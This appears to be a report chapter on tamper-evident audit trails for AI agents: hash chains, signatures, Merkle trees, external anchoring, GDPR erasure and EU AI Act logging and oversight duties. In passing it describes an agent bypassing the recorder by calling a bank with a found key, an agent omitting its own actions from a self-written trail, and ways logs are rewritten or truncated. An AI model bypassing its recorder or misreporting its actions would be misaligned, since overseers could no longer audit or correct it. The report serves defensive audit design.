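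Sharif's draft also protects privacy by storing a hash of a tool call's values instead of the values. Someone with only the trail could not see that invoice 5120 was for 80,000 euros or check that amount against the threshold. Under the draft, companies that need the original data should keep it in a separate store with its own access controls. If that store is lost, the hash can't be reversed to recover the amount, but someone who knows every other detail of the payment may be able to find it by trying plausible amounts until one produces the same hash.

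The IETF's register lists Sharif's proposal as an individual draft that belongs to no publication stream, so it is not an IETF standard. The current version expires in February 2027 and, like every such draft, carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. A supplier that advertises an "IETF-compliant" audit trail on the basis of this draft has followed one author's proposal.

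### What the reviewer saw and did

An audit trail that names the approver can still mislead if it doesn't record what the approver saw. Suppose the supplier's account had changed, but the warning failed to load on Maria Keller's screen. An entry with only her name, the time and "approved" would make the loss look like her mistake. With a copy of the screen, an investigator could find the fault in the software.

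*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from confusion between people and software about who is doing what. Ordinary system logs miss this confusion because they record only inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. The paper proposes recording when authority passes from one party to another, what happened at each checkpoint, how people and the system resolved misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision.

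For invoice 5120, that would mean storing when Keller opened the request and when she decided, the documents she consulted, any value she changed and any question she sent back to the agent. If the request had first gone to a colleague on holiday, the trail should also show when it passed to Keller.

The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a dispute over a chatbot's wrong advice to a passenger. These examples make the gap plausible but don't show whether investigators reach better conclusions with the extra records. Software can store a screen and a timestamp automatically, but a person has to judge whether an exchange was a misunderstanding. The company could therefore start with what its approval screen can record without extra work from the reviewer.

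These records also describe employees' behaviour in detail. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that keeping everything creates surveillance risks, and recommends limits on purpose, access and retention. For example, an investigator looking into a lost payment may need to know that a reviewer decided in four seconds, but the reviewer's manager does not need a daily table of decision times.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

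Many models write out reasoning before they propose an action, and designs for audit trails differ on whether to record it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between providers and model versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it. Sharif allows a hash of the reasoning but not the text. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual IETF draft, would let a record include reasoning where the model exposes it.

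Keeping the agent's written reasoning can give investigators a lead. If the invoice agent wrote that it was treating a supplier's email as confirmation of a new account, they would know which email to examine first. But the reasoning may not reflect what produced the action, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Investigators also don't need it to decide whether the company followed its approval rule, because that depends on the amount and the people involved.

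A reasonable compromise is to put the hash in the audit trail and, where the contract permits, keep the text in a separate store with restricted access and a short retention period. The hash lets an investigator confirm that nobody has altered the text since. An investigator cannot recover deleted text from its hash, so the company should extend the retention period as soon as a dispute begins.

### Responsibility across several agents

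When agents pass work to one another, a log often records only the last agent. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an auditor cannot see who started the task or how the add-on came to be involved. Nian and colleagues' own tool, Aegis, has this weakness because it records the immediate caller and the session, but not the full chain behind them.

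If the payment for invoice 5120 went to the wrong account, the delegation field helps locate the error. If the invoice agent requested payment to that account, the error arose before the payment agent received the task. If it requested payment to the account on file, the error arose later. Bindschaedler and colleagues link each delegated action to the entry in the requesting agent's log that caused it. They also want a signed statement of the authority passed between agents that belong to different organisations, because the receiving company could otherwise claim instructions it never had.

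Auditing is harder when several organisations are involved, because each holds only part of the record. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

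Kühlewind and Birkholz would have the user's software, the agents and the outside services each keep records of their own part, joined by a shared identifier. They distinguish four kinds of record:

- Interaction records contain requests, approvals and refusals.
- Action records contain what took effect at a tool or service.
- Delegation records contain the authority that one party gave another, with its limits.
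- Authorisation records contain each change in what an agent may do, such as a new permission or its expiry.

Here the user's original request would include the word "cheap", and the delegation records would show where that condition disappeared. The airline would have its own record of the request it received, so the user would not have to rely on any agent's account. The design does not help if a service does not keep records or if all the parties collude. The shared identifier also reduces privacy by letting organisations connect a user's activity across services.

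Finding the component that failed does not settle who must pay for the failure, and the law may not distinguish between components. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treats a chain of several services and a model as one system, with one provider and one deployer.

### Events that never reach the record

An audit trail can have all the right fields and still be missing events. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives them all.

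Jing's control system for agents wrote its audit trail to a single file. In Jing's measurements, the trail was complete when one process wrote to the file at a time, but it lost records without any error message when several processes wrote at once.

| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Such losses usually happen when two processes find the end of the file at the same moment and both write there, so one record overwrites the other. If a process writes a record in several pieces, another record can land between them. Jing found 12 such torn lines. The software skipped damaged lines when it read the file, so the trail looked intact unless someone counted those lines separately.

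These percentages come from a stress test, and a company with a few thousand records a month would have far fewer collisions. But the losses would happen at busy times, such as the end of the month, when many payments go out together. A test with one agent and one payment would not reveal the fault.

Jing fixed the problem of lost records by making each process lock the file, write the whole record in one operation and wait until the disk had stored it. No records were lost in five runs at each number of writers tested, up to eight, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid collisions by sending all events through a single writer. Their complete recorder added a median of 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a bank transfer takes.

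Sequence numbers make remaining losses visible. If the trail goes from entry 1041 to 1043, entry 1042 is missing. The component that intercepts the tool call should number it before sending it to the recorder, because if the recorder numbers events as they arrive, an event lost on the way leaves no gap. A missing final entry leaves no gap either, so Sharif ends each session with a closing record, which should include the number of entries.

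The harness should also write an entry, such as "about to pay invoice 5120", before it pays. If the server then fails before recording the result, the company can see that the entry has no result and knows to ask the bank. Had the harness paid first, the same failure would have left a payment with no entry. The harness should therefore refuse to pay when it cannot write the first entry, although this means a full disk can stop every payment until someone fixes it.

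None of these remedies helps with an action that bypasses the recorder. If an agent finds the bank's key and calls the bank directly, the recorder receives nothing, and the sequence numbers continue without a gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the component that handles tool calls in protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. They have not built this, and it would make a bypass harder but not impossible. An auditor can find the missing payment by comparing the audit record with the bank's statement.

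The agent should not write the trail itself, because it could omit its own actions. Sharif permits self-recording for agents with little or no verified identity and recommends an independent recorder for the rest. In a competing draft, the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge them. If the company runs that platform, an outsider still has to trust the company to record everything.

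### What investigators can recover from a damaged trail

Other systems may hold some of the information lost from the audit trail. The bank has the payment's amount, account and time, the mail server may still have the invoice, and the approval software may have recorded logins.

Nian and colleagues also tested a way to identify which agent wrote a text when its labels are missing. The method slightly alters each agent's choice of words as it writes, in a pattern that someone with a key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, it scored only 22% to 24%, while other methods scored at most 4%. A company must install the method before an incident, and it can identify which agent wrote a text but not who approved a payment.

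Analysis cannot recover a missing field if no other data indicates its value. If no system stored who approved invoice 5120, the company can only ask its employees what they remember.

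## Making the log tamper-evident

An audit trail entry naming Maria Keller as the person who approved the 80,000-euro payment for invoice 5120 is of little use if somebody could have typed in her name a week later. Suppliers of logging software often call their records "immutable", a word with three possible meanings. They differ in what happens when a database administrator tries to replace Keller's name with a colleague's.

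Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a record before a set date. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent edits, but a later check reveals them. If the company only has a policy of not editing its logs, an edit goes through and probably nobody ever finds out.

An outsider can check a tamper-evident log for changes, but has to trust that write-protected storage blocked them. Detecting a deletion doesn't restore the deleted entries, however. Schneier and Kelsey note in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion takes write-once hardware or a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. At PocketOS, a single call deleted a database and its backups. An audit trail in the same storage could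 have been deleted too, however good its cryptography.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on a four-level scale.

| Level | What protects the entries | What happens if an administrator edits an old entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing | Nobody can tell |
| 1: append-only | The system does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together | The outcome depends on whether the administrator can get around the system |
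| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a hash of the one before it | The hashes after the edit no longer match |
| 3: signed | Entries or batches also carry digital signatures | An outsider can detect the edit without relying on the company's own system |

Of the approaches to agent safety and auditing that Nian and colleagues compared, only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Their own tool, Aegis, checks a tool call and produces a hash-chained, signed record within a few milliseconds, so processing time does not explain why so few approaches offer this protection.

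The scale ranks techniques regardless of who controls them. If the signing key is stored on the same server as the log, an administrator of that server can forge a level 3 log. A level 1 log on write-once storage run by another organisation may be much harder to falsify. A supplier's claim of level 3 therefore means little unless the supplier also says who holds the key.

### A chain of three entries

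The hashes that tie an approval to one payment can also tie the entries of a log together. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whatever the length of the input, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct two different inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the complete entry before it. In slightly simplified form, Sharif's draft log format uses the rule

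previous_hash(N) = SHA-256(entry N−1)

The first entry has no predecessor, so its field is empty. Since each entry includes its own "previous hash" field, every hash depends indirectly on all the entries before it. For invoice 5120 the chain might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
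| 1 | 14:05, payment proposed, 80,000 euros | none | a91c |
| 2 | 14:32, Maria Keller approved | a91c | 5e07 |
| 3 | 14:33, payment sent, bank reference 77120 | 5e07 | c3d2 |

Suppose the payment turns out to have gone to a fraudster, and an administrator who wants to protect Keller puts another employee's name in entry 2. An auditor later recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones:

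1. Entry 1 has no predecessor and an empty field. This check passes.
2. The hash of entry 1 is a91c, and entry 2 contains a91c. This check passes too.
3. The hash of entry 2 is now 81bf, but entry 3 contains 5e07. This check fails.

The auditor knows that someone changed either entry 2 or the hash stored in entry 3, but not what entry 2 used to say. Only a backup can supply Keller's name. Removing entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 would also break the chain.

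An unaltered log can fail the same check if two programs write the same entry differently. If one puts the amount before the time and the other puts it after, the content is identical but the hashes differ. Sharif prescribes a format that allows only one way to write each entry, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues.

### What the chain does not reveal

The administrator in the example could have avoided detection by also replacing 5e07 in entry 3 with 81bf. Entry 3 is the last one, so no later entry contains its hash, and every check would pass. In a longer log, the administrator would have to recompute all the later entries, but a computer can do that quickly and without any secret. A bare hash chain therefore reveals careless edits and damaged files, but not a rewrite by someone who controls the whole log.

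The end of the log is another weak point. If somebody deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ma and Tsudik call this truncation in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, and consider it a realistic attack because an intruder wants to remove the most recent entries, which may record the break-in.

A company can also keep two valid versions of its log and show one to its auditor and the other to the steel supplier. This is called a fork, and neither the auditor nor the supplier can detect it from their version alone.

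### Signatures, changing keys and copies elsewhere

Digital signatures make the log harder to rewrite. The recorder signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the secret key can recompute the hashes but cannot produce new signatures. The administrator can still delete entries from the end of the log, because the signatures on the remaining entries stay valid. The company itself can also sign a rewritten log at any time.

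In Sharif's March 2026 draft, signatures are optional and are made with the agent's own key. An intruder who takes over the agent's machine could therefore probably sign entries, which is another reason to keep the signing key on a separate recorder.

Even a well-guarded key may leak one day. If an intruder steals an ordinary signing key on Thursday, they can forge Monday's entries too. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining protection against this, which researchers call forward integrity: a key stolen today must not help anyone alter yesterday's entries. Schneier and Kelsey combined this idea with a hash chain. Their scheme works as follows:

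1. When the log starts, the recorder shares a secret key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the recorder computes the chain's latest hash and uses the current key to produce an authentication code for it. Nobody without that key can produce the same code.
3. The recorder hashes the current key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old key for good.

Hashing works in one direction, so an intruder who finds Thursday's key can compute Friday's but not Monday's. The trusted machine still has A₀ and can derive every key to check the whole log. Anyone who controls that machine can therefore rewrite the whole log. If the company runs both machines, the scheme protects it against intruders but does not protect the steel supplier against the company.

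Schneier and Kelsey believed that the trusted machine would notice missing entries the next time it communicated with the recorder. Ma and Tsudik reply that it may not know how many entries there should be. An intruder who deletes the last hour of entries cannot add a valid closing entry, and if the recorder resumes work, its new codes will not fit the shortened log. But anyone who inspects the log before the recorder resumes will see only what looks like a period with no activity. Ma and Tsudik propose merging each new signature into a single combined signature and erasing the separate ones. To remove the last ten entries undetected, an intruder would need the combined signature as it stood before they were added, which no longer exists. The drawback of the basic version is that an auditor who wants to verify one entry has to verify them all.

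Neither method stops a company from rewriting its own log. Detecting that requires someone outside the company to hold a copy of the latest hash. Every midnight, for example, the company could send its external auditor the hash of its last entry and the number of entries, a practice called anchoring. If anyone later changes or removes an entry from before midnight, the log no longer produces the hash the auditor holds. The auditor learns nothing about the payments from the 32-byte hash. The company can still rewrite entries made since midnight until it sends the next hash, so its choice of how often to send hashes determines how much recent history it could rewrite.

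Schneier and Kelsey also describe a method that needs no outside service, in which each of two machines regularly records the other's latest hash in its own log. If the invoice company and the steel supplier did this every day, neither could rewrite last month's entries without contradicting the other's log.

| What somebody does | Hash chain alone | With signatures | With changing keys | With the latest hash held elsewhere |
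|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an old entry and leaves the rest | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edits an old entry and recomputes the rest | Not detected | Detected, unless they have the key | Detected, if the entry is older than the theft of the key | Detected, if the entry is older than the last copy |
| Removes the latest entries | Not detected | Not detected | Detected once the log resumes or closes | Detected, if the entries are older than the last copy |
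| Shows two parties different versions | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Detected, if both check against the same copy |

All of this depends on someone checking the log. Crosby and Wallach argued in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that if a log's operator knows nobody will audit an entry, the operator can alter it undetected, so the log is by definition not tamper-evident. An auditor who files the midnight hashes but never compares them with the log gives the company no reason not to alter it.

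### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is inefficient. To confirm that an entry from January belongs to the log whose latest hash arrived in December, an auditor needs every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach calculated that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. Their alternative needed 3 kilobytes. It builds on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of one after another.

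Suppose a log has four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄. The recorder hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, does the same with h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄, and then hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together. The result, called the root, depends on all four entries, and the company sends it to the auditor.

To prove later that entry 3 belongs to the set, the company gives the auditor the entry, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the root on file. If they match, entry 3 was in the log and nobody has changed it since. The auditor doesn't see the other entries, only two hashes computed from them.

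A proof for a set of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the set adds one more. A set of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The invoice company would need almost nine years to fill such a tree at 10,000 tool calls a month.

An auditor also needs proof that this week's tree agrees with last week's, which a proof that an entry belongs to a tree does not provide. Crosby and Wallach's main contribution was a short proof of this as well. Suppose the auditor received one root on Monday, when the log had three entries, and another on Friday, when it had seven. The company sends five hashes: the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, the separate hashes of entries 3 and 4, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the hash of entry 7. The auditor can rebuild Monday's root from the first two and Friday's root from all five. If both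 match the roots on file, the first three entries are the same in both versions. If the company had switched on Wednesday to a version that changed any of those three entries, it could not produce this proof.

Tamper-evident logging is fast enough for a finance department. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core in 2009, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing.

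### Whom an outsider has to trust

In these examples the auditor keeps the hash, which is convenient, but it can be kept elsewhere. The main difference between the options is whose honesty the evidence depends on.

| Where the evidence is | Who has to be honest or reliable | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage and can change its settings | People with access to the storage |
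| Timestamping service | The service | Anyone who accepts the service's certificates |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, unless outsiders monitor it | Anyone with the entry and a proof |
| Public blockchain | No single organisation, but the network has to keep working and most of it must not collude | Anyone with the entry and a proof |

Unlike the other methods, write-once storage preserves the entries themselves. Crosby and Wallach object that its security depends on the equipment working correctly, which an outsider cannot verify. In practice, the weak point is often the account that holds the storage. Write-once storage does not protect the log from an administrator who can shorten the retention period or close the account.

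A timestamping service receives a hash of the log and returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. This is cheap and simple, and the service never sees the log. But the statement proves only that a version existed, so a company could have two versions stamped on the same day and later present whichever suits it. The company can make this harder by numbering its hashes and also sending each one to the other party.

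A transparency log publishes its entries in a Merkle tree that anyone can monitor. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, is designed to expose wrongly issued website certificates. An operator who shows different versions of the log to different people risks discovery when those people compare the tree's root hashes. The parties to a dispute still have to agree on which log to treat as authoritative.

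A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under common rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder publishes the root of each batch of events on a public blockchain, with a link to the previous root. If the company publishes two roots for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. This works only if outsiders know which blockchain account belongs to the company, so the company must announce it beforehand. Many of the cheaper networks rely on one operator to put transactions in order, so using them still requires some trust in a single organisation. Users can bypass that operator, but this is slower and leaves recent entries without an outside copy for longer.

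### The Flight Recorder's cost and detection rates

Bindschaedler and colleagues added the protective layers one at a time and measured each step on artificial workloads of 10,000 events.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Time that the slowest 1% exceeded | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 microseconds | 31 microseconds | 272 | 0% | 0% |
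| Structured fields | 6 microseconds | 10 microseconds | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain added | 48 microseconds | 77 microseconds | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| Merkle trees added | 49 microseconds | 4 milliseconds | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| Blockchain anchoring added | 48 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 | 100% | 100% |

Almost all the extra bytes come from the structured fields, and the chain adds one byte. The slow cases happen because the recorder builds a tree and signs a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event. A company could do this work in the background. The full system detected all the tampering in the tests, including every reordering of entries, and raised no false alarms.

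The hash chain's 90% detection rate comes from a test in which the researchers tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and only the change to the last entry escaped detection. A bare chain therefore leaves one entry in 10,000 unprotected against a simple edit, rather than one in ten, but an intruder has most reason to remove that entry. The figures for forks show how the chain would fare against a complete rewrite, since a rewrite is a fork whose original version has been discarded.

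There is some reason to doubt the 100% result for Merkle trees without anchoring. The tree exposes a change to the last entry because the recorder has already stored the hashes of the finished batch, but an intruder who controls the machine could presumably recompute those too. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting the removal of entries from the end of the log after a break-in requires a copy on another machine. They also devised the attacks they tested and did not compare their system with a timestamping service or any other alternative to a blockchain.

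Publishing one root for every hundred events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a layer 2 network, which processes transactions and settles them in bulk on Ethereum. Publishing the same roots directly on Ethereum would cost $6,885. Both figures combine measured processing effort with assumed fees, which fluctuate.

Publishing a root after every hundred events would be too infrequent for the invoice company. At 10,000 events a month, it would publish one only about every seven hours, and somebody could rewrite most of a working day's log before the next one. Publishing a root every hour instead would cost about $1.65 a month on the layer 2 network and nearly $5,000 on Ethereum.

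### When a blockchain adds nothing

Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built a blockchain system, consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may find a timestamping service or a transparency log cheaper and simpler. A public blockchain becomes worthwhile when organisations get into a dispute without having agreed on a neutral party, because by then it is too late to choose one.

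A log on a private blockchain that the company runs alone is no better protected against tampering than one in the company's own database, because the company controls every computer that holds a copy and can rewrite them all. A supplier who advertises "blockchain-secured logs" should therefore be able to name the other organisations that run the network.

A blockchain also cannot replace a lost log. The published root proves that certain entries existed, but it does not contain them. If the company deletes the entries or refuses to hand them over, the supplier has a valid proof of entries it cannot read. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that the parties need a separate agreement on who stores the entries and who may see them.

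In many payment disputes, the bank's records already provide independent evidence of the transfer. They do not show whether Keller approved it, so a copy kept outside the company is most useful for the approval records.

### Entries written after a break-in

Suppose an intruder takes over the recorder at 15:00. If an outside copy of the latest hash exists from 14:59, any later change to entries up to that point can be detected. But from 15:00 the intruder can make the recorder log that Keller approved a payment she never saw, and the entry will have a correct hash, a valid signature and a place in the next published root. Schneier and Kelsey state that once an attacker controls the machine, no security measure can protect the entries that follow. False entries also pass the log's checks when a company lies from the start or a software fault records the wrong amount.

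Evidence from other machines helps where more cryptography on the same machine does not. If Keller's approval carries a signature from a key that only her own device holds, an intruder on the recorder cannot forge that signature. An intruder can also falsify times if the machine sets its own clock, so Sharif recommends comparing them with the times in other systems' responses, such as a bank's confirmation of a payment.

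Investigators struggle to tell when the break-in happened, because entries from before and after it look equally valid. If they can establish only that it happened between Tuesday and Thursday, they have to treat every entry since Tuesday as doubtful unless another system confirms it.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

Some of the company's invoices come from freelancers, so the audit trail contains their names and bank accounts. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires the company to erase this data once it no longer needs it and any legal retention period has ended. But if the company deletes an entry from a hash chain, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it, and an auditor cannot tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up.

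The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The Flight Recorder encrypts the full content of each event and stores it separately. The chain contains only a hash of that content and a few details, such as the time and the name of the tool. The company can then delete a freelancer's data without breaking the chain.

Deleting the content is harder if copies exist in backups or write-once storage. The company can then destroy the encryption key instead, which makes all the copies unreadable at once. The Flight Recorder's design complicates this because it derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so that a company can show an auditor three events from a batch of 100 without revealing the rest. If the company deletes only one event's key, it can derive the same key again. It would have to destroy the batch key, after re-encrypting the other 99 events if it still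 needed them, and also the master secret that all the batch keys come from. Giving each freelancer's data an independent random key would make erasure simpler, but the company would have more keys to manage.

Sharif's March draft instead replaces the deleted entry with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the entry's number, time and place in the chain, records the reason for the deletion, and stores the original entry's hash so that checking software accepts the gap. But anyone who can write to the log could use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing approval and give data protection as the reason. A company that uses tombstones should require a second person to approve each one and record that approval as a new entry at the end of the chain.

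Crosby and Wallach offer a better safeguard for routine deletions. The hashes in their tree can cover attributes of each event, such as whether the company still has to keep it. The company can then delete old events and prove to an auditor that it removed none that it should have kept.

All these methods leave a hash behind, which Europe's data protection authorities accept only under certain conditions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which the authorities' joint board adopted in July, treat a hash of personal data as personal data. A plain hash is generally not enough protection on a public blockchain because somebody may be able to guess the original, as with hashed payment amounts. The board prefers a hash made with a secret key or a salt, which is a long random number. If the company deletes the original data and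 the salt, nobody should be able to link the remaining hash to the freelancer, as long as the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure.

The board also describes cryptographic commitments, which let a company fix a value now without revealing it and prove later what it was. With the strongest kind, once the company has deleted the value and the secret needed to prove it, what remains cannot be used to recover or even recognise the data. The board is less confident about encryption, because data that stay on a blockchain indefinitely will outlast the protection of any encryption method.

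The guidelines are not entirely consistent on hashes. One paragraph lists a keyed hash among the better forms for personal data that has to go on a blockchain, but a later one advises against storing personal data there in clear, encrypted or hashed form. The safest reading is that a salted hash is tolerable if the company can show that it needs one and can make it anonymous on request. The board recommends considering other tools if a company does not need a blockchain's strong integrity.

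The guidelines address blockchains, and parts of them do not apply to a blockchain that a single organisation runs for itself. They apply even less directly to an ordinary hash-chained log. But the board's reasoning about what a hash can reveal applies wherever the hash is stored, and the board suggests that its safeguards could be useful more widely. The invoice company could therefore add a fresh salt to each freelancer's data before hashing, store the salt with the data, and delete both together. It would publish only the root of each batch, which combines many such hashes. If it only needs to correct a freelancer's details, it can often add a new entry that cancels the old one, a method the board accepts in some cases.

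Whether the leftover hash counts as personal data may also depend on who holds it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the board's draft follows the EU's Court of Justice in treating the same data as personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them. By that test, a timestamping service that holds only a root would probably have anonymous data, while the company would have personal data for as long as it kept the salt. The final wording may differ, since the board took comments until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026).

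## What laws and standards require

Data protection law limits how long an invoice company can keep a freelancer's bank details. Other rules require organisations to record what certain systems do, keep the records for minimum periods of months or years, and appoint people who can intervene. Legislators wrote few of these rules with AI agents in mind. The best-known is the EU's AI Act, whose relevant parts do not apply until December 2027.

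### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one. Or it can serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. These include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

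Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the invoice company's agent would normally fall outside these rules, even when it sends 62,000 euros. But if the same company used an agent to rank job applicants, that agent would normally be high-risk. Its provider could claim an exemption by arguing that the agent performs only a narrow procedural task, but according to the law firm Cooley, the provider would still have to register the system in an EU database. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established.

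### Logging and retention

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
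- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

For most systems, the article does not list the fields to log, so the recruitment agent's provider has to work out which events serve these purposes. Those would presumably include each ranking, each change of model and each time a recruiter overruled the agent. The article does not expressly require the recruiter's name.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same requirement on deployers. Spain's AI supervisory agency reproduces Article 19 in its guide to record-keeping (AESIA, 2025).

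If the recruitment agent runs on the provider's servers and the company sees only a dashboard, the provider controls most of the logs, so the company should secure a contractual right to export them. It should also treat six months as a minimum, because a rejected applicant may complain after eight months, and a company that deleted everything at six would have little evidence to defend itself. Banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation that EU financial law already requires of them. For the invoice agent, the minimum is set by tax and accounting law, which in most countries requires businesses to keep invoices for several years.

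### Oversight without approval of every action

Article 14 is mainly a design rule for providers. A high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

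- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents immediately, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Reviewers approved so many dangerous actions in the 2026 experiments that it is doubtful whether overseers can do what Article 14 calls for.

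None of this requires a person to approve every action. It may be enough for a recruiter to watch the agent's rankings and be able to overrule or stop it. There is still a good argument that some actions need a checkpoint. If the agent sends rejection letters by itself, a recruiter who reads them an hour later cannot withdraw them. The power to "disregard, override or reverse" is of little use for an irreversible action unless the software holds the action for review first. This argument depends on what the particular agent does, and no court has tested it because the oversight duty does not yet apply.

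The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a stadium's camera footage and compares them with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Article 12, these systems' logs must also record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

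The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, but they may request it up to 48 hours afterwards. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

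### Hash chains are not in the Act

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 of the AI Act do not require hash-chained or "immutable" records, although suppliers of logging software sometimes claim that the Act does. The articles do not mention hashes, digital signatures, write-once storage or tamper-evidence. A provider could meet the wording of Article 12 with an ordinary database, but a log that left out the events relevant to risk would fail it, even if the log were hash-chained.

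The best legal argument for protecting logs comes from Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. An authority could reasonably expect this protection to extend to the log, but the article prescribes no method. AESIA's non-binding guide is more explicit. It recommends protecting records against unauthorised access, unwanted modification, loss and destruction, and suggests redundant servers, access controls and regular reviews, but it doesn't mention hash chains. In one of its examples, the system administrator both runs the record system and manages its storage, so the guide evidently allows a setup in which one person might be able to rewrite the log.

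A company may still want a tamper-evident log as evidence in a dispute, including for the invoice agent, which the Act's logging rules do not cover.

### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The reasons were late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, according to the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026). The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged.

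Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cooley explains that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an older system if its design stays materially the same. Providers of agents may replace the language model several times a year, so whether they stay exempt will depend largely on whether that counts as a significant change.

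The rules for products may also become lighter. The Omnibus exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add equivalent ones to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing safety law gives equal protection. In those cases it may limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

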